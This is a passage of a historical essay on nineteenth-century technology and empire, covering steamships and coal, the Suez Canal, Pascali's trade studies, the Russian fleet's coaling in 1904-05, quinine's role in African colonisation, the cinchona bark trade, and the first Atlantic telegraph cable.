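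Steamers had a slower effect in West Africa. In 1832 Macgregor Laird, John Laird's brother, took two steamers up the Niger, one of them iron. They could travel against the current, but only nine of the 48 Europeans came home, and most of the others died of fever. Regular steamer traffic became practical only after crews began taking quinine. The river also fell so low in the dry season that a steamer could be stranded for months, as one of Laird's was.

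By the late 1870s several British firms were running steamers on the Niger, and in 1879 George Goldie merged them into one company. The company kept armed steamers on the river, and naval gunboats shelled towns that resisted the traders. Its hold on the lower Niger supported Britain's claim to the region at the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885. Rapids limited where steamers could go. On the Congo, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, working for the Belgian king, had to have steamers carried in pieces around more than 200 miles of cataracts to use the river above them. Steam gave Europeans an advantage on navigable rivers but very little on land beyond them.

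### Why early ocean steamers carried so little cargo

An ocean steamer had to carry its own fuel, and every ton of coal took the place of a ton of cargo. Sea History (1992), a maritime history magazine, gives typical figures. A simple engine, in which steam pushes a piston once before it escapes, worked at about 20 pounds of pressure per square inch and burned more than four pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. Later engines needed two pounds or less.

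Take a ship whose engines produce 2,000 horsepower on a 20-day voyage. They run for 480 hours and deliver 960,000 horsepower-hours. At four pounds each, the ship burns 3.84 million pounds of coal, or about 1,710 long tons of 2,240 pounds. At two pounds, it burns half as much. If the ship can carry 3,000 tons of coal and cargo together, the saving raises its cargo by two thirds:

| Length of voyage | Coal at 4 lb | Cargo at 4 lb | Coal at 2 lb | Cargo at 2 lb |
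|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 860 tons | 2,140 tons | 430 tons | 2,570 tons |
| 20 days | 1,710 tons | 1,290 tons | 860 tons | 2,140 tons |
| 35 days | 3,000 tons | none | 1,500 tons | 1,500 tons |

On a 35-day voyage without refuelling, the older ship had room only for its own coal. Stopping for coal freed some space but took time, and the coal was expensive because somebody had to ship it there. Sail was therefore cheaper beyond a certain distance, which grew as engines improved, as *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* from The Geography of Transport Systems explains.

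Owners could also save coal by steaming slowly. The power a ship needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a ship that slows down by a tenth needs about 27 percent less power. It burns about 19 percent less coal over the whole voyage, even though the voyage takes longer. *Suez* (Jacks, Meissner and Wolf, 2024) assumes that cargo steamers averaged 5.5 knots in 1856 and 7 knots in 1890, against 4 knots for sailing ships.

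In *From Sail to Steam*, a preliminary draft, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) studied nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915. After allowing for differences in route, season and shipmaster, they estimate that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 percent, and by more in winter than in summer. They also found that steamers' speeds varied more than those of sailing ships, and concluded that speed mattered more than reliability. But faster ships usually show a larger spread in knots, and the comparison mixes old steamers with new ones, so it doesn't show how far a merchant could trust a particular steamer's arrival date.

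Operators of the earliest ocean steamers made their money from passengers, mail and valuable goods, where speed could command a higher fare or freight rate. Government mail contracts supported the British lines that opened regular services across the Atlantic and towards India around 1840. Meanwhile, sailing ships also gained faster hulls and better rigging.

### The compound engine and the Suez Canal

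A compound engine expands steam first in a small high-pressure cylinder and then in a larger low-pressure one. In a single cylinder, steam cools as it expands and chills the metal, so some of the next charge condenses before it can do any work. Splitting the expansion between two cylinders reduces this loss. The Glasgow engineers Charles Randolph and John Elder patented their version in 1853. GG Archives' *Coal Used in Steamships* dates its first commercial use to 1856, when the Pacific Steam Navigation Company fitted it to two ships at a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch. The full fuel saving required boilers that could safely hold about 60 pounds per square inch, which spread in the following decade. Ships also needed condensers that returned fresh water to the boiler, because seawater left a crust of salt.

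In November 1869 the Suez Canal opened between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. It cut the voyage from Liverpool to Bombay by 4,393 nautical miles, or about two fifths, but this mainly benefited steamships. Sailing ships could hardly use the canal, because they needed a tow through it and then faced difficult winds in the Red Sea. The first sailing ship to pass through was wrecked just south of Suez. Between 1876 and 1886, sailing ships made up less than 0.2 percent of the canal's traffic.

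Historians have disagreed about whether the Suez Canal or the engine displaced sail. Jacks and colleagues calculated the cost of sending a ton of goods by steam and by sail on 201 routes. In 1860 steam cost 40 percent more than sail on routes that the canal would not affect and 61 percent more on those that it would. Immediately after the canal opened in 1869, steam's cost relative to sail was lower on the canal routes than on the others. By 1875 steam was cheaper than sail on both. The calculation assumes that every owner used the best engine available and that sailing ships never got faster, which probably makes steam look cheap too early. Still, the results support both explanations. Only the engine can explain why steam displaced sail on the Atlantic, and the canal explains why it did so quickly on the much longer routes to India and China, where sail should have lasted longer.

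| Route or trade | Approximate period when steam displaced sail |
|---|---|
| Short sea crossings, mail and first-class passengers | 1820s to 1840s |
| Britain to the Mediterranean, general cargo | 1850s and 1860s |
| Emigrants across the North Atlantic | mid-1860s |
| Bulk cargo across the North Atlantic | 1870s |
| Britain to India and China | 1870s and early 1880s |
| Australia and the west coast of the Americas | after 1890 |
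| Last large-scale use of sail in international trade | about 1910 |

The British government had opposed the Suez Canal in the 1850s and 1860s, fearing that it would weaken Britain's hold on India and let France expand in East Africa. Benjamin Disraeli, the prime minister, reversed that policy in 1875 by buying the Egyptian ruler's 44 percent stake in the canal company. In 1878, during a crisis with Russia, he moved about 7,000 Indian soldiers through the canal to Malta. Moving them around Africa would have taken months. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and kept troops there for more than seventy years.

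The Suez Canal did less for Britain's trade than for its strategy. Jacks and colleagues found that exports between pairs of countries whose trade could use the canal rose by 72 percent relative to exports between other pairs, after an adjustment period of about five years. Multiplying this by those pairs' 17 percent share of trade, they suggest that the canal raised world trade by about 12 percent. But the same test on another set of trade records gives a rise of only about 25 percent, which would mean about 4 percent more world trade. The calculation also assumes that none of the new trade replaced trade elsewhere. The abstract of a later version of *Suez* keeps the 72 percent figure but gives no estimate for world trade.

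Trade to and from Britain gained less than other trade on canal routes in all four data sets, though the difference is statistically weak in two. Japan did especially well. British ships carried most of the canal's traffic, so Britain could earn money shipping other countries' goods.

### Who gained from the trade

World trade grew several times over between 1850 and 1913. It is hard to tell how much of this growth steam caused, because steamers went where trade was already growing. *The Wind of Change* (Pascali, 2017) uses wind patterns to address this problem. Because of the prevailing winds, a round trip by clipper, a fast sailing ship, took about as long from Lisbon to Cape Verde as from Lisbon to Salvador in Brazil. By steamer, the trip to Cape Verde took half as long as the one to Salvador. Steam therefore cut travel times between some countries much more than between others, for reasons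 unrelated to their economies.

Pascali divided the oceans into half-degree squares and used wind and current data to compute the fastest routes between countries by sail and by steam. The computed times matched surviving logbooks well. In the draft of the study, Pascali (2014) found that trade between countries followed sailing times in the 1850s, a mixture of sailing and steaming times in the 1860s, and steaming times from the 1870s. This is good evidence that steam changed who traded with whom, and the timing of the change matches the shipping records.

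The size of the effect is much less certain. On Pascali's conservative estimates, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), steam produced at least half of the growth in world trade between 1850 and 1905. His 2014 draft gives a similar figure, 53 percent for 1860 to 1900. He assumed that steam halved shipping times, multiplied that reduction by the estimated response of trade to shipping time, and divided by the actual growth in trade. The estimated response depends on how he weighted trading partners, and its lowest and highest values would give 49 and 80 percent. If steam cut times everywhere by as much as it did at Barcelona, the same calculation would give 65 to 75 percent.

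A deeper problem is that Pascali's estimate for the world is based on differences between countries. Wind patterns provide evidence that countries favoured by steam gained trade relative to others, but some of that gain may have come out of the others' trade. In that case, steam added less to world trade than Pascali calculated. Jacks and Pendakur (2008), in *Global Trade and the Maritime Transport Revolution*, reached a very different answer using freight rates, the price of shipping goods. They found no evidence that cheaper shipping was the main cause of the trade boom after 1870, and attributed most of it to growing incomes. Pascali objects that freight rates are a poor measure of technology because they also depend on demand and on cartels among the shipping lines. He is right, but shipping time doesn't measure cost either. Steam clearly redirected trade, but the estimate that it caused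 "about half" of trade's growth is best treated as a rough guess, in the upper middle of the plausible range.

Few countries became richer as a result. *Is globalization good?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports that the new trade lowered income per head on average, and that most wealthy countries neither gained nor lost. Growth fell by a third in countries whose rulers faced few legal limits and rose by a tenth in countries whose rulers faced strong ones. Pascali thinks investors put money into manufacturing only where the law protected them, while other countries specialised in crops and raw materials. The Association points out that cause and effect may run the other way, since manufacturing countries tend to develop better institutions.

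*Great Divergence* (Pascali, 2017), a short article for general readers, calls the wave of trade brought by steamships the major driver of the gap between rich and poor countries in the later nineteenth century. The estimated effect seems smaller than that. Income per head grew by 1.1 percent a year in the richest quarter of countries and 0.9 percent in the rest, and Pascali attributes about half of that difference to steam, which adds up to about 5 percent over fifty years. The income results also rest on only 36 countries, and historians' estimates of income for many poor countries in 1850 are not much better than guesses. Still, the evidence suggests that trade by steamship did little to change the balance among the great powers and somewhat widened the gap between them and much of Asia and Africa.

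### Dependence on coal

Sailing ships needed food, water and a safe place for repairs, but steamers also needed coal and could go only as far as it lasted. An article in Time describes a chain of coaling stations that grew up at roughly equal distances along the route through the Suez Canal, from Gibraltar to Malta, Port Said, Aden and Bombay. Britain held all of these except Port Said, which it controlled after 1882. It also had Ceylon, Singapore and Hong Kong farther east, and the Cape and the Falkland Islands in the south.

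For decades, sailing ships carried much of the coal that steamships burned. *The Collier Problem* quotes an estimate that P&O, the British line to India and the Far East, needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamers. Steamships on the main routes thus created work for sailing ships on the side routes, which is one reason the changeover from sail to steam took so long.

Coaling stations mattered less to ordinary cargo ships than to warships and mail steamers. Loading coal was slow and expensive, and the economic historian Knick Harley concluded that cargo steamers from Britain rarely found it worthwhile to stop for it on the way out. Warships depended on the stations because they burned far more coal at speed and could not know in advance how far they would have to go. Mail steamers also depended on them because they had timetables to keep.

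Britain's larger advantage was its coal. Welsh steam coal burned hotter and more cleanly than most, and British steamers kept using it even after mines opened in India and South Africa. Coal also gave British shipowners an outbound cargo. Britain exported light, valuable manufactured goods and imported bulky food and raw materials, so many ships would otherwise have left half empty. In 1913 coal made up about 10 percent of British exports by value and more than 85 percent by volume.

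Even a rich great power could have to rely on British ships. Between 1907 and 1909 the United States sent sixteen battleships around the world to display its strength. Warwick Brown found that about 90 percent of the coal they burned was American, but American coal ships delivered only 7.5 percent of the total, while British ones delivered 70 percent. According to a confidential memorandum, the navy could not have made the voyage with its own resources.

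### The Russian fleet's voyage, 1904 to 1905

Russia had already learned the same thing in wartime. Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, in February 1904, and Russia decided to send its Baltic fleet to the Far East, a voyage of about 18,000 nautical miles. Britain had been Japan's ally since 1902 and would not let the Russians coal in its ports, and neutral countries risked Japanese protests if they allowed it.

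Russia hired a German shipping company, the Hamburg-America Line, to meet the fleet with coal along the way. According to Hamann (2003), a German study of the operation, the company's director, Albert Ballin, had sent agents to St Petersburg in December 1903, before the war began. As many as eighty steamers worked at once. Some followed ships through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea, and the rest supplied the main force as it sailed around Africa.

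Even with colliers, the fleet needed somewhere to load. It reached Dakar, in French West Africa, on 12 November 1904. Vladimir Semenoff, an officer on the flagship, recalled in *Coaling at Sea, 1905* that the colliers were waiting but the Russians could not start loading at once. The French authorities wanted them to leave, although France was their ally. The commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, was unsure when he could next refuel, so he ordered far more coal than the bunkers could hold, and the crews piled it in passages and on deck.

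The main force reached Madagascar in December 1904. Port Arthur surrendered at the start of January, and the Russian ships that the fleet had set out to join were lost. The fleet then had to wait while the shipping company reconsidered the risk of going on. Under a new contract on 21 February, Russia was to buy eleven steamers, but Hamann found that these never supplied the main force. Other ships from the company accompanied it to the coast of Indochina under Russian escort.

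Britain watched the suppliers as well as the fleet. In March 1905 the Board of Customs (1905) reported to the Foreign Office on the *Syfang*, a steamer that had just arrived from Hamburg at Barry, a Welsh coal port. Its chief officer said it used to be called the *Johannisberger*, a name on the list of ships suspected of coaling the Russians. According to JACAR, the Japanese government's historical archive, Japan knew of the plan by May 1904, five months before the fleet sailed.

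On 27 and 28 May 1905 the Japanese destroyed the Russian fleet in the Tsushima Strait. The need for coal contributed to the defeat only indirectly. The Russians still had plenty on board, but their coaling stops had given Japan time to repair its ships after the siege of Port Arthur. The long voyage had also fouled the Russian hulls with weed and exhausted the crews, and the extra coal Rozhestvensky loaded before the battle made his ships slower and lower in the water. The Japanese would probably have won anyway, because they had better gunnery and far more battle experience.

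The voyage shows both the strength and the limit of Britain's hold on coal. A state with enough money and a willing neutral supplier could move a battle fleet halfway around the world without using a British port. But the voyage took more than seven months, the fleet arrived in poor condition, and the enemy knew its movements.

### Did steam cancel Britain's lead?

In the 1840s Britain had the largest sailing fleet and the most experienced seamen, and some British politicians feared that steam would make both less valuable. In 1844 the Prince de Joinville, a French admiral and son of the king, argued in a pamphlet that steam gave France a chance to challenge Britain at sea. The next year Lord Palmerston, a former foreign secretary, told Parliament that steam had thrown a bridge across the Channel. An invader no longer needed to wait for a favourable wind, and Britain's blockading squadrons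 might not arrive in time to stop one.

The British had reason to worry about French steamships. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, the first ship of the line designed around a steam engine and a screw propeller. By the end of that decade the French had almost as many steam ships of the line as the British, although Britain had been far ahead under sail, and France then took a brief lead in armoured ships. Steam also made blockade harder. In the Napoleonic Wars, sailing squadrons could watch a French port for months. A steam squadron had to keep sending ships away for coal, so it needed more of them to keep the same number on station.

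Steam may have made skill under sail less important. In the Barcelona records, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that steam saved less time on British ships than on Spanish, French or Italian ones. British sailing ships may already have been faster, so their rivals gained more by switching. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the British ships may have worked different routes.

Britain's lead was nevertheless at least as large after the change to steam. In the 1860s it had more shipyards, cheaper iron and more engineers than any other country, and it could replace an obsolete fleet faster than France could. Its merchant fleet also did well, with about two fifths of the world's steam tonnage under the British flag in 1914. The pessimists of the 1840s were right that steam would wipe out an old advantage, but they underestimated how far the new one would depend on coal and heavy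 industry, in which Britain was even further ahead.

That kind of lead depended on the industry behind it, and by 1900 Germany and the United States each made more steel than Britain. The Royal Navy also began to give up coal, which had served it well, for oil. Oil gave a ship more speed and range than the same weight of coal, and sailors could load it with pumps instead of shovels, but Britain had almost no oil of its own. In 1914, weeks before the First World War, the government bought a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure a supply from Persia.

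## Did quinine make the conquest of Africa possible?

Macgregor Laird's steamers could travel up the Niger in 1832, but fever killed most of the Europeans aboard. By then European doctors had known a remedy for malaria for two centuries. On the usual account, Europeans could survive the journey once doctors began giving them quinine every day while they were well, instead of waiting for them to fall ill.

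### What quinine does in the body

A parasite called *Plasmodium* causes malaria. A mosquito injects it, and it multiplies in the liver for a week or more without causing symptoms. Then it enters the red blood cells, multiplies again and bursts them, which brings on the fever. Quinine kills the parasite in the blood, probably by stopping it from getting rid of the toxic waste from digesting haemoglobin. It doesn't affect the parasite in the liver, so someone who takes quinine daily can still catch malaria. But the drug kills most of the parasites as they reach the blood, before there are enough to cause serious illness.

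Treating malaria with quinine takes large doses for about a week. Prevention takes smaller doses without a break, since the body clears half of a dose in roughly half a day, and must continue for a while after the traveller leaves. *Monthly Summary*, a nineteenth-century column of medical news, reported a Dr Jones's advice to keep taking quinine for at least ten days after exposure. Jones thought fever came from vapours in unhealthy places, but ten days roughly covers the time the parasite spends in the liver.

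In tropical Africa most malaria comes from *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest species. *Plasmodium vivax*, common in southern Europe and Asia, can lie dormant in the liver and cause relapses months later, which quinine can't prevent. Quinine also has no effect on yellow fever, a viral disease that killed many Europeans on the West African coast. Doctors could not always tell yellow fever from malaria, so old statistics of "fever" deaths often include both.

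### From bark to the Niger

Quinine comes from the bark of the cinchona, an Andean tree. According to *Natural Products That Changed Society*, Jesuit missionaries noticed that the Incas used the bark to stop shivering when they worked in cold streams, and guessed that it might also stop the shivering of malaria. *Discovery of Cinchona as Antimalarial, Viceroyalty of Peru, Circa 1630* (Rojas-Jaimes, Rodríguez-Gómez and Lombardi, 2026) traces the discovery through early documents. For the next two centuries patients drank the powdered bark mixed with liquid. Some kinds of cinchona contain many times more quinine than others, so doctors could never be sure of the dose. After Pelletier and Caventou isolated quinine in 1820, a ship's surgeon could weigh out a dose in grains of about 65 milligrams each.

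In 1841 the British government sent three steamers up the Niger to sign treaties against the slave trade and start a model farm. The surgeons had quinine and gave some to the sick. In an 1846 letter to the *Lancet*, Thomas Thomson, acting surgeon of the *Soudan*, admitted that he had tried it in only a few early cases, in doses of two or three grains. He thought larger doses would have worked better. He later gave eight to ten grains a day to Europeans with fever on the island of Fernando Po, and all of them recovered.

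Thomson then experimented on himself, taking one or two full doses a day in 1842 while he collected specimens in the woods around Fernando Po and Cameroon. He stayed well. He gave up the drug on the way home, caught a fever in England for the first time, and had it again the following September. A relapsing species of malaria would explain this, since the daily doses would have kept the parasite down in his blood without clearing it from his liver.

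In 1854 Laird sent out the steamer *Pleiad* under an Admiralty contract. William Balfour Baikie, a naval surgeon, took command after the intended leader died. He wrote in his journal, quoted in Live Breathe Scotland's *William Balfour Baikie*, that once in the river he gave every European about five grains of quinine in wine each morning and evening.

| | 1841 expedition | 1854 expedition |
|---|---|---|
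| Europeans aboard | 145 | 12 |
| Black crew | 158 | 54 |
| Days on the river | 40 to 64, depending on the ship | 118 |
| Use of quinine | Small doses for some of the sick | About 10 grains a day for every European |
| Europeans who died of river fever | 40 | 0 |

Far Outliers' *Quinine's Role in Exploring Africa* (2019) credits quinine with the survival of all 66 people on the *Pleiad*. But Baikie's journal mentions doses only for the Europeans, and none of the black crew on the 1841 Niger expedition died of river fever either. *Medical History of the 1841 Niger expedition*, by the surgeon James McWilliam, records fever in 11 of the 25 black crewmen who had joined in England and in none of the 133 who had joined on the African coast. People who grow up with malaria acquire a partial immunity, which fades after years elsewhere. In *The White Man's Grave* (1961), the American historian Philip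 Curtin considered an inherited racial immunity unlikely or insignificant.

The evidence from the *Pleiad* therefore rests on twelve men. About 28 percent of the Europeans on the 1841 expedition died. If each of Baikie's twelve had run the same risk, the chance that all would survive was about 2 percent. On the *Wilberforce*, though, only 7 of 56 Europeans died, and at that rate twelve men would all survive about one time in five. The *Pleiad* stayed on the river nearly twice as long as any of the 1841 ships, which makes its record more impressive. The Spectator's *Successful African Exploration*, published in 1855, gave quinine most of the credit but also praised the planning and the officers.

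Advocates of daily quinine soon had a larger example. In 1856 only seven of the 1,680 men in the navy's African squadron died of fever, and all of them had taken quinine. But the squadron was cruising offshore, where few mosquitoes could reach it, so it is a poor comparison for a garrison on land.

### Why fewer Europeans died

Curtin spent decades collecting death rates for soldiers in the tropics. According to Bioeconometrician's *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)*, he found that fevers killed 41 percent of British soldiers in Sierra Leone each year between 1816 and 1837, compared with 0.2 percent of African soldiers. Army records put British deaths in Sierra Leone from all causes at 483 per thousand a year. *Statistical Reports on the Sickness, Mortality, and Invaliding among the Troops*, an 1840 review of those records, lowered the figure to 350 because many of the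 men had died in the Gambia. Death rates were even higher in the Gambia, where a detachment of 108 men landed in May 1825, as the rains began, and 87 were dead by 21 September.

Headrick, drawing on Curtin's research, estimated that Europeans' first-year death rates fell from 250–750 per thousand before the middle of the century to 50–100 afterwards. *Colonialism, malaria, and the decolonization of global health* cites a similar estimate by the historian Raymond Dumett, of 70 or 80 per thousand a year among white residents of Lagos and Freetown, both civilians and soldiers, in the late 1800s. Death rates were much higher among Europeans in the interior.

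The size of the fall in the death rate depends on the starting point. A second 1840 review of the army's reports put the rate outside the worst years at about 170 per thousand. A fall from 170 to 75 is a little over half, compared with almost four fifths if the starting point is 350. Yellow fever, which quinine does not prevent, probably caused some of the worst years. The review also described a run of years between 1830 and 1836 so healthy that people thought the danger had passed, although nobody was yet giving garrisons daily quinine.

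Doctors also gradually stopped bleeding feverish patients and dosing them with mercury, which Thomson had still given alongside quinine. Commanders learned to move men to ships or higher ground when fever broke out. Cleaner water cut deaths from dysentery and typhoid, though not from malaria.

Shorter stays also reduced deaths, even if the coast itself was no safer. At 350 deaths per thousand a year, spread evenly, about 58 men per thousand would die in a two-month campaign. In January 1874, during the dry season, Garnet Wolseley landed about 2,500 British troops on the Gold Coast. They took Kumasi, the capital of the Asante kingdom, and were back aboard ship within about two months. Few of them died, but they had also taken quinine every day and drunk filtered water, so their survival doesn't show which precaution worked.

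Replacing European soldiers with Africans reduced European deaths the most. On Curtin's early figures, a garrison of 1,000 Europeans would lose about 410 men to fever in a year, while a garrison of 100 Europeans and 900 local Africans would lose about 43, even without quinine. This substitution worked less well when armies took Africans far from home. *Malaria's contribution to World War One* (Brabin 2014) reports that the British in East Africa exempted African and Indian troops from the general order to take quinine. Malaria killed 2,839 of the 68,914 indigenous men who caught it there, or about 4 percent, compared with less than 1 percent of cases in Brabin's other category of troops.

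Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the fall in deaths. Quinine probably accounts for much of the fall in malaria deaths on the coast before about 1870, because it was the only effective drug against the disease. Ronald Ross did not show that mosquitoes carry the parasite until 1897, so earlier attempts to avoid malaria were mostly guesswork. Quinine accounts for much less of the fall in deaths from all causes, and for none of any deaths avoided by sending fewer Europeans.

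### Conquest without much quinine

In *The Tools of Empire*, Headrick argued that regular doses of quinine removed the barrier that had kept Europeans out of the African interior. Explorers and missionaries went there in growing numbers after Baikie's voyage, but governments were much slower to follow. In 1865 a British parliamentary committee recommended withdrawing from most of West Africa. When Britain declared the Gold Coast a colony in 1874, the first three men offered the governorship refused it because of the risk to their health. James Maxwell accepted, took office on 4 March, and died of malaria the same month. The partition of the continent did not get properly under way for another decade.

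The delay might only mean that quinine was necessary but not sufficient, as Headrick later put it. The French case is a bigger problem for his argument. William Cohen (1983), in *Malaria and French Imperialism*, argued that French forces used little quinine even into the twentieth century, and that many of their men continued to die of malaria while the empire steadily grew. Effective doses could cause vomiting, headaches and ringing in the ears. Many French doctors also kept blaming malaria on vapours from the soil long after Alphonse Laveran, a French army doctor, saw the parasite under a microscope in 1880. The school that trained French colonial officials was still teaching the vapour theory in 1902.

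Cohen argued that the fall in European death rates was a result of conquest, not its cause. France recruited Africans in the territories it had already taken and used them to conquer the next ones, so fewer Europeans had to fight. Once the fighting stopped, transport and living conditions improved and the remaining Europeans became healthier. Death rates among French troops in Tunisia fell from 61 per thousand in 1881, the year of the invasion, to 12 in 1892. In Cochinchina, now southern Vietnam, they fell from 115 in 1861 to 29 in 1892. In the French Sudan, roughly modern Mali, the rate during the conquest was 280 per thousand, not far below that of Sierra Leone before quinine.

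A weak point in his argument is that sending fewer Europeans lowers the number of deaths, but lowers the death rate only if those who still go are better off than before. That is plausible, since officers had servants, better food and often a horse, but it needs separate evidence. Peace might also have made quinine more effective, because a daily drug is much easier to hand out in a barracks than on the march.

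The French invasion of Madagascar in 1895 is the extreme case of a conquest that succeeded despite heavy losses to disease. France sent about 15,000 soldiers and several thousand porters, and put many of them to work building a road for supply wagons through the marshy lowlands. Only about 25 men died in combat, while disease, mostly malaria, killed about 6,000. The commander, General Jacques Duchesne, finally left the road and marched a light column to the capital, which surrendered at the end of September.

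That refutes the strong version of Headrick's claim, but not his point that cheap conquests tempted governments. One government accepted terrible losses once, in Madagascar, but that doesn't show that Britain, whose politicians had been ready to leave West Africa in 1865, would have accepted them across the continent. African soldiers could do most of the fighting, but Europeans still commanded them and ran the colonies afterwards, and experienced officials would have been hard to keep in posts where a third of them died each year. Quinine probably affected how many Europeans could stay in tropical Africa, and how far inland, more than whether Europe could conquer it.

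No econometric study seems to have measured quinine's effect on colonisation as Miotto and Pascali did for the chronometer. Matthias Flueckiger and Ludwig come nearest, but they examine whether a climate suited to malaria explains differences in urban growth within African countries, and leave out quinine. In the best-known economic study to use Curtin's figures, published in 2001, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tested whether colonies with high settler death rates ended up with worse institutions. The economist David Albouy later objected that they had mixed death rates from campaigns with those from barracks, and had assigned many countries a rate from elsewhere.

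A direct test would compare malarial and healthy districts before and after quinine came into use. This comparison is difficult because within about twenty years European governments claimed nearly the whole continent, malarial or not, for reasons that had little to do with local disease.

### Who controlled the bark

Until the 1860s nearly all cinchona bark came from South America. *Cultivating China's Cinchona* describes how Clements Markham and Richard Spruce smuggled out seeds for British plantations in India, partly to protect British rule there from malaria and partly to save the cost of importing bark. The Dutch started their own plantations in Java. In 1865 they bought seeds from Charles Ledger, a British trader in South America, and the trees grown from them were unusually rich in quinine.

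Roersch van der Hoogte (2015), in a Utrecht thesis, explains why the Dutch won. Their government estate tested bark in a laboratory and bred from the best of Ledger's trees, whose bark held between 5 and 13 percent quinine. The kind the British mostly planted held little more than 1 percent. Ledger bark sold for 17.58 guilders a kilogram at an Amsterdam auction in April 1877, and the other kind sold for 3.36. The estate gave private planters seeds and advice, and by 1890 the Dutch colony had 128 cinchona plantations.

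The British government had wanted a cheap fever drug for India, and a mixture of the other active substances in cinchona bark was a reasonable choice. *The Fever Tree* reports a trial on 2,472 malaria patients in Madras from 1866 to 1868, in which quinine failed in 7 cases per thousand and three related drugs failed in 6 to 23 per thousand. But drug manufacturers preferred pure quinine, so they wanted the richest bark. Ceylon's cinchona plantations shrank from nearly 26,000 acres in 1883 to 482 in 1898.

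Scarcity of quinine cannot have been holding back the conquest by the mid-1880s. During its boom, Ceylon was then exporting about seven million kilograms of bark a year. Even at 1 percent quinine, that would have supplied nearly 300,000 men with Baikie's dose for a year, far more than the number of Europeans in tropical Africa. Most of it went elsewhere. An 1896 notice, *The Originator of the Quinine Industry*, repeated a manufacturer's complaint that Java's trees were producing more than the world could consume.

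The Dutch grew the bark but could not at first set its price. German drug companies were the largest buyers, and around 1900 they led an international cartel that dominated the quinine market. In 1913 the Dutch colonial government sponsored an agreement that fixed a price for bark. Andrew Goss, in *Building the World's Supply of Quinine*, regards this agreement as the start of the first pharmaceutical cartel. The First World War then cut German companies off from their customers and suppliers. Roersch van der Hoogte and Pieters (2015), in *Science, industry and the colonial state*, found that Dutch growers and manufacturers controlled the cartel by 1920.

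The bark was a chokepoint during the war, meaning a scarce input whose controller can deny others the use of a technology. The Dutch were neutral, and the Allies bought from their plantations in Asia, while the British naval blockade left Germany and Austria-Hungary short. Britain requisitioned all the quinine in the country and issued more than 25 tons of it in 1916. Brabin reports that Germany produced its own quinine at a research station in East Africa, and that the shortage led its chemists to develop a synthetic drug, pamaquine, by 1925.

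Plentiful quinine did not protect the Allies from malaria. In Macedonia, in northern Greece and the surrounding region, the disease virtually immobilised the British, French and German armies for three years. When the War Office asked 129 British officers about preventive quinine, only 14 thought it had any value. Clarke, in *Malaria*, told a Bristol medical society in 1919 that preventive quinine had failed as a whole in Macedonia but seemed to have reduced sickness. Shanks (2016), in *Historical Review*, points to how quickly the drug wears off and how hard it was to make soldiers take it. An army of 100,000 could not supervise each dose as Baikie could with twelve men. Most of the malaria in Macedonia was also of the relapsing kind.

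Brabin's totals are almost no help in judging how much the shortage of quinine harmed Germany. They show that 4.15 percent of the Central Powers' soldiers with malaria died, against 0.63 percent on the Allied side. But all 23,351 deaths in the first figure come from the highest estimate for the Turkish army, while the cases include Germans whose deaths he could not count. On the Western Front, where the war was decided, German troops had fewer than one case of malaria per thousand men.

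Quinine therefore hardly affected the balance of power among the great powers, even in a war in which one side could keep it from the other. It did more to change the balance between Europe and tropical Africa, by helping Europeans live in places that other Europeans had already claimed or that African soldiers had taken for them.

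## How much power did the telegraph give Britain?

Any government with the money could buy quinine in peacetime, but few could build or run a submarine telegraph cable. For several decades, nearly all the people who knew how were British. By 1900, a telegram from Paris to the French colony of Madagascar had to travel part of the way on British cables, and British officials could read it, delay it or refuse to pass it on.

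### Inside a submarine cable

Telegraph companies on land could hang bare wires from poles, because air hardly conducts electricity. Seawater conducts it well, so a submarine cable needs an unbroken coat of insulation around its copper core. Makers used gutta-percha, the dried latex of trees from Malaya and the islands around it. It softens in hot water, so a machine could press it around the wire, and it lasts for decades on the cold sea floor. Outer iron wires took the strain. The main market for gutta-percha was the British port of Singapore, but the trees also grew in the Dutch East Indies, so Inference's *Agents in the Ether* goes a little too far in saying that the financiers of the first Channel cable had gutta-percha only because Britain had expanded into Southeast Asia.

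A long cable also stores electricity. The copper and the seawater act like the two plates of a capacitor, and the current has to charge the cable before much of it reaches the far end. A sharp pulse from London therefore arrives as a slow rise and fall in current, and if the operator sends the next pulse too soon, the two run together. William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist later known as Lord Kelvin, worked out in the 1850s that the delay is proportional to r × c × L², where r is the resistance of each mile of wire, c is the charge each mile stores per volt, and L is the length. Doubling the length doubles the total resistance and the total charge, so the delay rises fourfold.

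Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, describes Thomson's long argument about this with Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who took charge of the Atlantic Telegraph Company's electrical department. In Whitehouse's own trials a signal took about half a second to pass through 1,000 miles of the Atlantic cable, so by Thomson's rule it would take about two seconds to pass through 2,000 miles. Scientific American's *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable* reported that the whole cable could carry about two and a half words a minute, a sixth of the speed between London and Paris.

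The company had raised £350,000 and promised investors a working cable within ten months, but the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought the job would cost about £2 million. On 5 August 1858, after five failures, crews finished laying the cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to the American president took about sixteen hours to send. Whitehouse applied very high voltages, which probably widened a flaw in the insulation, and by early September the cable had stopped working. The company blamed Whitehouse for almost everything, though Hunt thinks the promoter, Cyrus Field, and the chief engineer, Charles Tilston Bright, arguably bore comparable responsibility. A cable through the Red Sea failed soon afterwards. According to Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history blog, the official inquiry's 560-page report blamed poor design and operation and found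 nothing wrong with the idea of undersea cables.

The cable of 1866 had almost three times as much copper per mile, which cut its resistance to little more than a third. The *Great Eastern* was the only ship large enough to carry all of it. Its crew let the cable out over the stern through brakes, which had to keep it tight enough to lie evenly but not so tight that it snapped, as it had in 1865. After landing the new cable, they went back for the broken one, hooked it from more than two miles down, and spliced on enough new cable to finish it.

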